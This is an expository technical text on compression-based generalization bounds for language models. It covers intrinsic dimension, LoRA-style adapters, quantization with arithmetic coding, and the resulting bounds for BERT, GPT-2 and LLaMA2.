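Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, with the base model as $\theta_0$. They studied BERT and its successor RoBERTa, two families of models that predict masked words. Their tasks included MRPC, in which the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and QQP. MRPC has roughly 3,700 training pairs, and QQP is about a hundred times larger.

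A dense matrix $P$ with 1,000 columns would have taken 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-Large. Aghajanyan and colleagues used the Fastfood transform instead, a chain of random sign flips, a permutation, random scalings and fast mixing steps that imitates multiplication by a random matrix without storing one. They also tried a variant in which a few of the $d$ trained numbers scale the update of each layer, so that training can concentrate on the layers that matter for the task. For each model and dataset they ran 100 trainings with $d$ between 10 and 10,000, each at four learning rates. The resulting values of $d_{90}$ were:

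| Base model | MRPC | MRPC, with layer scaling | QQP | QQP, with layer scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC with 207 trained parameters. Matching 90% of the score can mean achieving a smaller share of the improvement. Aghajanyan and colleagues explain the threshold with an example in which full training reaches 85% accuracy, so the target is 76.5%. If guessing gives 50%, a model that hits the target has achieved about three quarters of full training's gain over guessing.

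To see where the low dimension comes from, they pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 updates and measured $d_{90}$ on six datasets every 10,000 updates. $d_{90}$ fell steadily, although the model never saw the labelled data during pretraining. The target for each checkpoint was 90% of what full fine-tuning of that same checkpoint achieved. Better checkpoints usually have higher targets, so an easier target probably does not explain the fall. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a restaurant review is positive, had a lower $d_{90}$ throughout than ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool language models.

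Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. This evidence is weaker, because Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain one architecture at many sizes and instead compared existing models from eight families, which differ in training data and method as well as size. The table also shows an exception on MRPC, where BERT-Large needed more coordinates than BERT-Base without layer scaling, but fewer with it. The trend with size therefore depends partly on which directions the subspace includes.

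Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret $w$ as an encoding of the task relative to the base model, and pretraining as learning a scheme that compresses tasks in general. This is close to the idea that code length measures what fine-tuning added. But $d_{90}$ is the number of coordinates needed to reach a certain score on one dataset, and a model can reach that score without learning the task as people understand it.

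### What their bound counts

From these measurements Aghajanyan and colleagues proceed to a generalization bound. With high probability, for a model trained with $d$ coordinates on $m$ examples,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right).$$

The total number of weights does not appear in the bound. The proof adapts the compression argument that Arora and colleagues published in 2018, which assumes that a classifier with $d$ parameters, each limited to $r$ possible values, can approximate the trained one. A "helper string" fixed in advance may supply anything else needed to decode this approximation. There are at most $r^d$ such classifiers, so the union bound limits the generalization gap to order $\sqrt{d \ln r / m}$. A model trained in a subspace already has this form, with the seed and the base model as the helper string, so it needs no approximation. Aghajanyan and colleagues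 leave out $\ln r$, treating it as a constant because the numerical precision is fixed.

The remaining formula counts coordinates but omits the factor $\ln r$, which is large. For 32-bit numbers it is about 22, which widens the gap by a factor of 4.7. On MRPC, 207 coordinates take 6,624 bits, and with 3,700 examples the square-root bound allows a gap of 79 points, which is vacuous for a task with two labels. On QQP, 774 coordinates take 24,768 bits, but QQP has so many more examples that the bound allows a gap of only 15 points, so the smaller adapter has the weaker guarantee. To bring the gap on MRPC down to 30 points, a code could use only about 4.5 bits per coordinate.

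Araya and colleagues derive a bound for subspace training that keeps the logarithmic factor. They imagine a grid laid over the part of the subspace within a distance $\rho$ of the origin, fine enough that moving to the nearest grid point changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\eta$ is the spacing this requires, then

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + 2\varepsilon + c\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(3\rho/\eta) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

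where $c$ depends only on the range of the loss. The term $\ln(3\rho/\eta)$ does the work of $\ln r$: it is the precision, in nats, at which each coordinate has to be known. It can be large for a deep network, in which a small change in the weights may change the output a great deal.

Aghajanyan and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only models trained in the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight independently, and nobody had shown that it stays within a few hundred dimensions. The bound therefore does not cover the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa whose performance they used as the 100% mark.

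Their empirical evidence for a link between intrinsic dimension and generalization is a correlation. Across the checkpoints of the pretraining run, a lower $d_{90}$ went together with higher evaluation accuracy and a smaller relative generalization gap, which they define as the difference between training and evaluation accuracy divided by the evaluation error. (A model that errs on 5% of its training examples and 25% of the evaluation examples has a relative gap of 80%.) Longer pretraining could both lower $d_{90}$ and improve generalization, without the first causing the second. Measuring the correlation also requires held-out labels for every data point, and even a perfect correlation puts no limit on the error of the next model, whereas a computed bound does.

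The correlation can still help predict which models generalize well, even on datasets where the bound is vacuous, such as MRPC at 32 bits per coordinate. The theorem cannot explain the correlation on those datasets.

### Mutual information in place of code length

Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, measure the information in $w$ differently. Their quantity is the mutual information between the trained coordinates and the training sample $S$, that is, how much someone who sees $w$ learns about which sample was drawn. If training ignored the data, it would be zero. For an error rate, their bound is

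$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(h) - \hat{R}(h)\big]\Big| \le \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sqrt{\frac{I_P(w; S)}{2m}}\,\right],$$

where $I_P(w;S)$ is the mutual information for a given matrix $P$, in nats. It takes the place that $\ln 1/P(h)$ has in the compression bound. The two are closely related, because $w$ cannot carry more information about the sample than its average code length. Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, so for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR10 Nadjahi and colleagues rounded the coordinates and used the number of bits as an upper limit. The resulting bounds were non-vacuous.

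Their guarantee is an average over possible training samples and subspaces, whereas a compression bound applies to the specific model that was trained. The compression bound is therefore more useful to someone who has fine-tuned one adapter on one dataset.

Nadjahi and colleagues also extend the result to networks whose weights lie near the subspace but not in it. The extension adds a penalty proportional to the average distance between the trained weights and their projection onto the subspace, multiplied by the largest rate at which the loss can change as the weights move. This penalty limits how much the original model and its compressed substitute can differ on new data, which is the step missing from the decomposition of Negrea and colleagues. The extension worked for a three-layer network trained on MNIST in a way that kept its weights close to the subspace. It is unlikely to work well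 for language models. Lotfi and colleagues rejected a related approach because the constant it requires grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Low-rank updates

Lotfi and colleagues avoid storing each random direction separately by building $P$ as a Kronecker product $Q_1 \otimes Q_2$ of two random matrices, each with $\sqrt{D}$ rows and $\sqrt{d}$ columns. To compute $Pw$, one arranges $w$ as a $\sqrt{d} \times \sqrt{d}$ matrix, multiplies it by $Q_1$ on the left and $Q_2^\top$ on the right, and unrolls the result into $D$ numbers. For the smallest GPT-2 with 30,000 coordinates, this reduces the number of stored entries from 3.7 trillion to 3.9 million. It saves memory during training but does not shorten the code, since describing $P$ already added nothing to its length.

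LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters by a different route. For each weight matrix $W$ with $a$ rows and $b$ columns, it freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{a \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times b}.$$

The update has rank at most $r$ and takes $r(a+b)$ trained numbers. At rank 1, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA cannot use fewer, because $B$ needs at least one full column and $A$ at least one full row, and their lengths are the widths of the layer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put the minimum for Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, at about 3 million trained numbers. Even if each number took only one bit, keeping the gap to ten points would take about 100 million training examples.

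SubLoRA removes this floor by generating the thin matrices from a short vector:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

The vector $Pw$ now has as many entries as all the LoRA matrices together. The function $\mathrm{LoRA}(\cdot)$ splits it into matrices $B$ and $A$ for each layer and adds their product to that layer's frozen weights. Training adjusts only $w$, so $d$ can take any value and the sender transmits only $d$ numbers. (Training needs a nonzero starting point, which a seed can also provide, because the gradients are zero when every $B$ and $A$ is zero.) Because $B$ and $A$ are multiplied together, the models that SubLoRA can reach form a curved surface rather than a flat subspace. Lotfi and colleagues found that combining LoRA with random projection gave better bounds in pretraining than either alone.

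LoRA-XS takes its directions from the base model. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. LoRA-XS computes the $r$ largest pieces of $W$ and collects their directions in $U$ and $V$ and their sizes in $\Sigma$. These three stay frozen, and training adjusts only $R$, a square matrix with $r$ rows and $r$ columns:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}.$$

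The receiver can compute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from the base model, so the message contains only the $r^2$ numbers in $R$, however wide the layer is. At $r = 1$, the single number strengthens or weakens the leading direction of $W$. According to Morris and colleagues, an adapter of this size still needs 560 numbers for a Llama-3 model with 70 billion weights, one for each of the seven matrices in each of its 80 layers.

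TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues introduced, replaces $R$ by a combination of fixed random matrices $G_1, \dots, G_u$:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i G_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Only the $u$ coefficients $v_i$ are trainable, and several weight matrices can share them. If all the matrices in the model share them, the adapter has only $u$ trained numbers, and $u$ can be 1. In the version that Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used on ten models, every weight matrix has its own random $G_i$, so even a single shared number changes each layer differently. Because there were so few numbers to set, they could search over adapters directly instead of using gradient-based training.

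| Method | Trained numbers | Smallest possible adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | $d$ for the whole model | 1 |
| LoRA | $r(a+b)$ per weight matrix | $a+b$ per weight matrix |
| SubLoRA | $d$ for the whole model | 1 |
| LoRA-XS | $r^2$ per weight matrix | 1 per weight matrix |
| TinyLoRA | $u$ per group of matrices that share them | 1 |

The update in TinyLoRA is linear in the trained numbers, so the fine-tuned weights have the form $\theta_0 + Pw$, as in the original subspace training. Here, though, the columns of $P$ depend on the base model as well as on a seed, which the bound permits if both were fixed before fine-tuning. This dependence restricts what fine-tuning can add, because the update to each matrix can only recombine some of that matrix's strongest directions.

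An adapter with one trained parameter, stored at 32 bits, can select among about 4.3 billion different models, so the number of parameters can't serve as its code length in bits. Because it can't select among more models than that, it can't be relied on to memorize more than 32 random yes-or-no labels.

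## Turning subspace coordinates into bits

A subspace dimension becomes a description length only once each coordinate has a finite precision. The code length is then roughly

$$C(h) \approx d \times (\text{bits per coordinate}) + \text{overhead},$$

so a bound needs coarse coordinates as well as few of them. Lotfi and colleagues got the cost down to about three bits per coordinate in their 2022 work on image classifiers, and they later used nearly the same procedure for GPT-2.

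### Rounding during training

The experimenter first runs ordinary subspace training at full precision for some chosen $d$, then picks a small number of levels $L$ and builds a codebook, a list of the $L$ values $c_1, \dots, c_L$ that a coordinate may take. The starting values can come from k-means, which sorts the trained coordinates into $L$ clusters and uses each cluster's average as a level. Lotfi and colleagues used k-means for GPT-2. For the image classifiers, they also tried levels evenly spaced between the smallest and largest coordinates, and they used this starting point for eight of the ten best bounds whose settings they list.

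Each coordinate then moves to its nearest level:

$$\hat{w}_i = c_{q(i)}, \qquad q(i) = \arg\min_k |w_i - c_k|.$$

Rounding the coordinates without further training can damage the model, because each coordinate shifts weights throughout the network. Training therefore continues with the rounding in place, which is called quantization-aware training. The network computes its loss from the rounded vector $\hat{w}$, while the optimizer updates the unrounded $w$.

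Rounding is a step function, so a tiny change in $w_i$ usually leaves $\hat{w}_i$ unchanged. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the optimizer can't use it to update $w_i$. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the gradient for $\hat{w}_i$ as the gradient for $w_i$. A coordinate can then move past the midpoint between two levels and switch to the other one. The levels move too, since each $c_k$ receives the sum of the gradients of all the coordinates currently assigned to it. In the image experiments, this phase lasted 30 passes over the data.

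At the end, the sender discards $w$ and keeps the codebook and one level index per coordinate. The bound must use the training error of this rounded model.

### Encoding 1,000 coordinates

Suppose that $d = 1{,}000$ and $L = 5$, and that after training the five levels occur with frequencies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. A code that ignores the frequencies needs $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits per coordinate, or 2,322 bits. But if the sender has already announced how often each level occurs, she only needs to identify one sequence among those with these counts. There are about $2^{1440}$ of them, far fewer than the $2^{2322}$ sequences of five symbols. The entropy of the frequencies gives nearly the same figure:

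$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k \approx 1.46 \text{ bits per coordinate.}$$

Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of this total. It represents the whole sequence as a single number between 0 and 1. The sender divides that interval into five parts whose widths are the frequencies, so the most common level gets the part from 0 to 0.7 and the next one gets the part from 0.7 to 0.8. If the first coordinate has the most common level, the sender keeps the part from 0 to 0.7 and divides it again in the same proportions. If the second coordinate has the next level, the part from 0.49 to 0.56 remains. After 1,000 coordinates the remaining interval is about $2^{-1457}$ wide, and 1,459 binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. The receiver repeats the divisions to recover the levels.

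Giving each level its own codeword would be simpler, but each codeword takes at least one bit, and the best such code needs 1,600 bits here. The difference is much larger when most coordinates share one level. The earlier calculation for GPT-2 on CoLA left at most an eighth of a bit for each of its 30,000 coordinates. This is possible only if at least 98% of them share one level and the code can use less than one bit per coordinate.

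The receiver also needs the codebook, at 16 bits per level, and the number of times each level occurs, at $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ bits per level. Lotfi and colleagues therefore arrive at a total of

$$C(h) \le \lceil d\,H(p) \rceil + L\,\big(16 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil\big) + 2.$$

In the example, the overhead for the five levels is $5 \times 26 = 130$ bits, and the whole message takes 1,589 bits. The table compares this code with others for the same coordinates. The last column gives the gap between training error and population risk that the square-root bound allows with 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, including the bits needed to specify the message's length.

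| Code | Coordinates (bits) | Codebook and counts (bits) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 32,000 | 0 | 47.1 |
| Five levels, frequencies ignored | 2,322 | 80 | 13.0 |
| Five levels, one codeword each | 1,600 | 130 | 11.0 |
| Five levels, arithmetic coding | 1,459 | 130 | 10.6 |

Most of the saving comes from using five levels instead of 32-bit numbers.

The codebook and the frequencies can depend on the training data, through the trained model, because both are part of the message and their bits count toward its length. The proof requires a code fixed in advance, but this applies only to the format. The sender and receiver must agree beforehand on how to read the codebook and the counts and how to run the arithmetic decoder.

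Finally, the experimenter repeats the procedure for several values of $d$, $L$ and the learning rate, keeps the lowest bound, and adds the few bits needed to specify the combination that produced it.

### Too few levels and too many

With a single level, every coordinate has the same value and the entropy is zero, so the message is very short. But training can then move the model only along one line in weight space, and the training error will usually stay high. More levels let the rounded vector lie closer to the one that training would have found at full precision, but they lengthen the message by increasing the entropy and enlarging the codebook. For 1,000 coordinates, fifty levels would add 1,300 bits of overhead, nearly as many as the coordinates themselves took in the example.

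Adding a level is worthwhile only if it lowers the training error by more than it widens the gap. In the example, 100 extra bits widen the gap by about a third of a percentage point, and one extra bit per coordinate widens it by 2.9 points. Choosing the dimension $d$ involves the same trade-off, because each extra direction can improve the fit but adds a coordinate to encode. Lotfi and colleagues allowed 7, 11, 30 or 50 levels in the image experiments, and all ten settings listed as best used 7 or 11. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) combines quantization with TinyLoRA for language models that are rewarded during training for answers that pass an automatic check.

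How much each bit raises the bound also depends on the amount of data. With 500,000 examples instead of 50,000, the same 100 bits would add only a tenth of a point, so a larger subspace or a finer codebook could improve the bound. The code length behind a published bound therefore suits a particular sample size. It is not necessarily the shortest description of what the model learned, and with more data from the same task, the best bound might well come from a longer code.

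### Counting every parameter at the same price

A cruder method leaves out the codebook and the entropy and charges a fixed number of bits for every trained number. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, do this for LoRA. If each number takes $q$ bits and the adapted matrices have $a_i$ rows and $b_i$ columns, a rank-$r$ adapter takes $N = q\,r\sum_i (a_i + b_i)$ bits. Their bound for an error rate is

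$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(h)-\hat{R}(h)\big]\Big| \le \sqrt{\frac{N\ln 2}{2m}}.$$

Like the bound of Nadjahi and colleagues, this bound uses mutual information, which here cannot exceed $N$ bits. It limits only the average generalization gap over possible training samples.

Zhu and colleagues use the formula to compare ways of fine-tuning. If $A$ is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only $B$, the formula no longer counts the bits for $A$. For square weight matrices, this halves $N$ and shrinks the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In practice, training only $B$ works about as well as training both matrices. On seven GLUE tasks, RoBERTa-Large averaged 87.2 with ordinary LoRA of rank 8 and 87.4 when training adjusted only $B$, but 85.1 when it adjusted only $A$. They argue that $A$ matters less because it selects features of a layer's input, which often contains redundant information,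 while $B$ has to produce the right output. In image classification, training a single matrix also generally left a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

The bound is far too loose to account for that smaller difference. The full LoRA adapter for RoBERTa-Large has about 800,000 trained parameters. With 16 bits per parameter, the formula bounds the generalization gap at about 23 on CoLA's 8,551 sentences, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Training only $B$ lowers the bound to about 14. Bringing it down to ten percentage points with the full adapter would require about 440 million examples. The bound may still rank the two adapters correctly, but it gives no guarantee for either.

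Later work has refined this kind of count without encoding a particular adapter. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves a version for adapters with one random factor. This bound holds with high probability instead of on average, and its gap grows as $\sqrt{r/m}$. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) reduces trained numbers to their signs, with one adjustable scale per layer. A single bound can cover the finitely many sign patterns, and a grid of possible scales adds only a logarithmic term. But even at one bit each, the 300,000 numbers in $B$ would be far too many for CoLA, so a useful bound on a dataset of that size needs a small subspace as well as coarse rounding.

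### The 2022 image bounds

Lotfi and colleagues gave the first full demonstration of the combined method on image classifiers. Their best MNIST bound, 11.6%, used 1,000 coordinates with seven levels and a compressed size of 0.38 kilobytes (at 8,192 bits per kilobyte). In 2019, Zhou and colleagues had compressed a pruned network to 6.23 kilobytes and obtained a bound of 46%. On ImageNet, the compressed size fell from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes, but the bound of 93.5% was still weak.

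To check that the subspace was responsible, Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the rounding and arithmetic coding. On MNIST they could delete 98.8% of the weights, but the remainder still took 6.5 kilobytes, and the bound rose to 47.9%. On CIFAR10 accuracy dropped sharply once they deleted about half the weights, and the bound was vacuous.

The published sizes work out to roughly 2.6 to 3.4 bits per coordinate, including overhead. Seven equally common levels would take 2.8 bits and eleven would take 3.5, so arithmetic coding can have saved only a modest amount, even though Lotfi and colleagues describe the frequencies of the levels as highly uneven. Using it also meant giving up a method from Zhou and colleagues, who spread their distribution $Q$ over slightly disturbed copies of the network to lower its divergence from the prior. Their calculation works only if every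 coordinate takes the same number of bits.

The experiments closest to fine-tuning started from a network already trained on other images. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR100 of photographs in 100 categories.

| Dataset | Bound from random weights | Size (KB) | Pretraining data | Bound after pretraining | Size of update (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
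| MNIST | 11.6% | 0.4 | SVHN | 9.0% | 0.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 0.8 | CIFAR10 | 28.2% | 0.9 |
| SVHN | 36.1% | 1.3 | ImageNet | 29.1% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 58.2% | 1.2 | ImageNet | 35.1% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR100 | 94.6% | 4.1 | ImageNet | 81.3% | 2.8 |

Pretraining improved every bound, but it clearly shortened the message only for CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. On FashionMNIST, encoding the update took slightly more bits than encoding the network trained from random weights, so the improvement in the bound must come from fewer training errors. A better base model can thus reduce training errors without shortening the message. The effect of pretraining is easiest to isolate on MNIST and FashionMNIST, where both networks had the same architecture. In the three cases with ImageNet pretraining, the pretrained network was also larger and had a different design.

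### Altered images and labels

If a short code reflects regularities in the data, destroying those regularities should lengthen the code or worsen the fit. Lotfi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with two networks of about 500,000 parameters. One was convolutional and applied the same small filters across the image, while the other connected every pixel to its first layer without regard to position. The convolutional network had better bounds on ordinary images. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage, while the other network did about as well as before because it did not rely on neighboring pixels. With shuffled labels, both networks had an error bound of 100% at every subspace dimension.

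In another test, a network designed to account for image rotations compressed better on rotated digits than an ordinary network of nearly equal size, but not on upright digits. The bit count therefore depends on how well the architecture suits the data, even when the number of parameters stays the same.

The result for shuffled labels follows from the earlier counting argument about short codewords, extended to models that fit their labels imperfectly. If the model assigns probability $p_i$ to the correct label of image $i$, a list of corrections that recovers all the labels takes about $\mathrm{NLL}(h) = -\sum_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over random labels of raw length $|\mathcal{D}|$,

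$$K(h) \ge |\mathcal{D}| - \mathrm{NLL}(h) - \log_2\frac{1}{\delta} - 2.$$

The model and its corrections together therefore take at least about as many bits as the random labels. CIFAR10's true labels take 20.3 kilobytes in raw form. The best network in these experiments reduced the total for model and corrections to 8.6 kilobytes, so the true labels contain a great deal of regularity that a small model can capture. The network with the smallest total was larger than the one with the best generalization bound. Widening the network eventually worsened the bound because the compressed size kept growing slowly.

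### Priors that have seen some of the data

All the bounds in the table use a data-independent prior. With a data-dependent prior, the experimenter trains the starting weights on one part of the sample and computes the bound from the rest. The other bounds then fall sharply, as CIFAR10's does. MNIST's falls from 11.6% to 1.4%, CIFAR100's from 94.6% to 44.4%, and ImageNet's from 93.5% to 40.9%. But on all six datasets the best update had zero coordinates, so the bound again comes only from testing the starting weights on held-out images. With 10,000 such images, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of only 1.2 points between measured and true error. Lotfi and colleagues found this simple test competitive with the more elaborate data-dependent bounds of earlier papers, and sometimes better.

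If the base model was pretrained on other data, all $m$ fine-tuning examples count toward the bound. Lotfi and colleagues accept such bounds as an explanation of fine-tuning, but not of the pretraining before it.

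## Bounds for language-model pretraining

In pretraining, the starting weights $\theta_0$ are random. The sender and receiver share no trained base model, so the code has to describe everything the model learned from its text. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for this case in their GPT-2 paper, using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. They measured loss in bits per token, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of $b$ bits corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among $2^b$ equally likely tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and any bound below that is non-vacuous.

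### Fitting text to the proof

The tokens in a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example and averaged the loss over its tokens. This is safe but loosens the bound, because 9 billion tokens become fewer than 9 million examples. They also computed bounds for chunks of 1,024 tokens drawn at random from the collection. The results were nearly the same, but the guarantee then applies to other chunks from this fixed collection rather than to new documents from the same source.

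Prediction smoothing gives the logarithmic loss the upper limit it otherwise lacks, by mixing the model's prediction $p_\theta$ with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

$$p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss on one token is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. The loss is smallest when the original model was certain and correct. The width of the range between these extremes is

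$$\Delta = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right).$$

A larger $\alpha$ narrows the range but makes the predictions worse. Smoothing can multiply the correct token's probability by $1-\alpha$ at worst, which adds at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ bits to the loss. For GPT-2's vocabulary the trade-off looks like this:

| $\alpha$ | Range $\Delta$ (bits) | Largest possible added loss (bits per token) |
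|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1 |

The complexity term of the bound is proportional to $\Delta$, so a model with a long code gains more from heavy smoothing than a model with a short one. Smoothing affects only the predictions, so the experimenter can choose $\alpha$ after training. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values, so recording the choice adds three bits to the code.

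The remaining obstacle is computing time. The bound contains the average loss over all the training documents, and measuring it would have taken eight GPUs three days. Lotfi and colleagues instead measured the loss on $n = 10{,}000$ documents drawn at random from the training set. The trained model is already fixed when this draw takes place, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate without a union bound over hypotheses. If $\hat{R}_n(h)$ is the average loss on the drawn documents, then

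$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_n(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{s\delta}}{2m}} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{(1-s)\delta}}{2n}}, \qquad s = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

The fraction $s$ divides the failure probability $\delta$ between the two square roots. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the last term adds about 0.23 bits to the bound. In exchange, the evaluation takes 45 minutes on one GPU.

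### The GPT-2 results

Lotfi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 from random weights with SubLoRA, rounded the coordinates, and compared the result with three alternatives: LoRA without the random projection, a linear random subspace without LoRA, and an ordinary GPT-2 whose weights they only rounded and encoded. The top-$k$ error is the share of correct tokens that are not among the model's $k$ most probable candidates.

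| | SubLoRA | LoRA only | Subspace only | Ordinary GPT-2 | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, bits per token | 12.12 | 13.09 | 14.59 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Bound, top-1 error | 96.41% | 100% | 96.52% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Bound, top-10 error | 77.90% | 84.37% | 79.36% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Bound, top-100 error | 58.34% | 67.26% | 75.95% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Validation loss, bits per token | 10.53 | 11.21 | 13.85 | 4.35 | – |

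These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pretraining. SubLoRA had the best bound on every measure, although the plain subspace came close on top-1 error. The ordinary GPT-2 needs hundreds of millions of bits even after rounding, far too many for a non-vacuous bound with fewer than 9 million examples. The SubLoRA bound exceeds the model's validation loss by about 1.6 bits. If the training loss was similar, that difference implies a code of very roughly 90,000 to 200,000 bits, depending on $\alpha$.

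This compression makes the model much worse at predicting text. The SubLoRA model's validation loss is 10.53 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, while the ordinary model's is 4.35 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 20. The ordinary model writes fluent but rambling sports journalism, whereas the SubLoRA model produces strings such as "are on the the under, but the then the day". The guarantee therefore applies to a model that has learned some statistics of English but can't write a sentence.

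Lotfi and colleagues also trained four larger GPT-2 variants, with 354 to 849 million parameters, and obtained bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They conclude that larger models compress and generalize better. All four bounds are lower than the smallest model's 12.12 bits, even though they tried far fewer settings for the larger models. However, the largest improvement is only 0.17 bits, the bounds do not fall steadily with size, and the top-100 error bounds are all slightly worse than the smallest model's. These results show that having more parameters need not worsen a model's bound, but they are weak evidence that larger models are simpler.

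Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether the bounds depend on word order by shuffling the tokens within each training sequence, so that the model could learn only which tokens tend to occur together. All the bounds became worse, and the top-1 bound became vacuous. The bounds on top-100 error and bits per token stayed non-vacuous, because a model can narrow down the next token by knowing which tokens are common and what the text is about. A non-vacuous bound in bits per token therefore does not show that a model has learned grammar.

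### Every token as an example

The number of documents limited these bounds more than anything else. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points*, Lotfi and colleagues count each token as an example instead. For a fixed hypothesis, they compare the loss at each position with the loss expected over all possible next tokens, given the text so far. The difference has an average of zero whatever the earlier tokens were. A running total of such differences is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games but may choose each stake in light of earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to drift, and it has the same form as Hoeffding's. The union bound then works as before, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

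$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] \le -\frac{1}{m}\log_2 p_h(x_{\le m}) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, and $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the loss range across positions. The range can differ between positions because a small added layer sets a separate $\alpha$ for each token.

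With 9 billion examples instead of fewer than 9 million, the budget grows about a thousandfold. For a complexity term of one bit and $\Delta = 18.8$, it rises from about 72,000 bits to 73 million. Training in a small subspace then worsens the bound, because the loss in accuracy outweighs the bits saved. Lotfi and colleagues got better bounds from less severe restrictions, such as Monarch matrices, which are products of two sparse matrices with a reordering step between them. They got equally good bounds by rounding the weights of the published GPT-2.

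They used the same approach for LLaMA2, Meta's 2023 model family. They took public versions with weights rounded to 2 bits each by the QuIP# method, compressed the files with gzip, and measured the loss on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Data | Bound, bits per token | Bound, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M, SubLoRA | OpenWebText | 10.49 | 90.44% |
| GPT-2 124M, LoRA on all linear layers | OpenWebText | 7.85 | 78.15% |
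| GPT-2 124M, Monarch matrices | OpenWebText | 7.65 | 75.87% |
| GPT-2 124M, rounded after training | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2 774M, rounded after training | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | Amber | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | Amber | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | Amber | 6.39 | 58.26% |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits with LLaMA2's smaller vocabulary, so all three LLaMA2 bounds are far from vacuous, and they cover models that write good text. The 70-billion-parameter model has the weakest guarantee of the three. Because the code uses a fixed number of bits per weight, this model's code is ten times as long as that of the 7-billion-parameter model. That makes the square-root term about 3.2 times as large, which outweighs the larger model's better predictions.

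To put the bound of 7.6 bits in context, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same type of bound for Markov chains, which are simple tables that predict each token from the last few. They compared the chains with versions of GPT-2 that could use only a limited number of earlier tokens.

| Earlier tokens visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, bound in bits | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |
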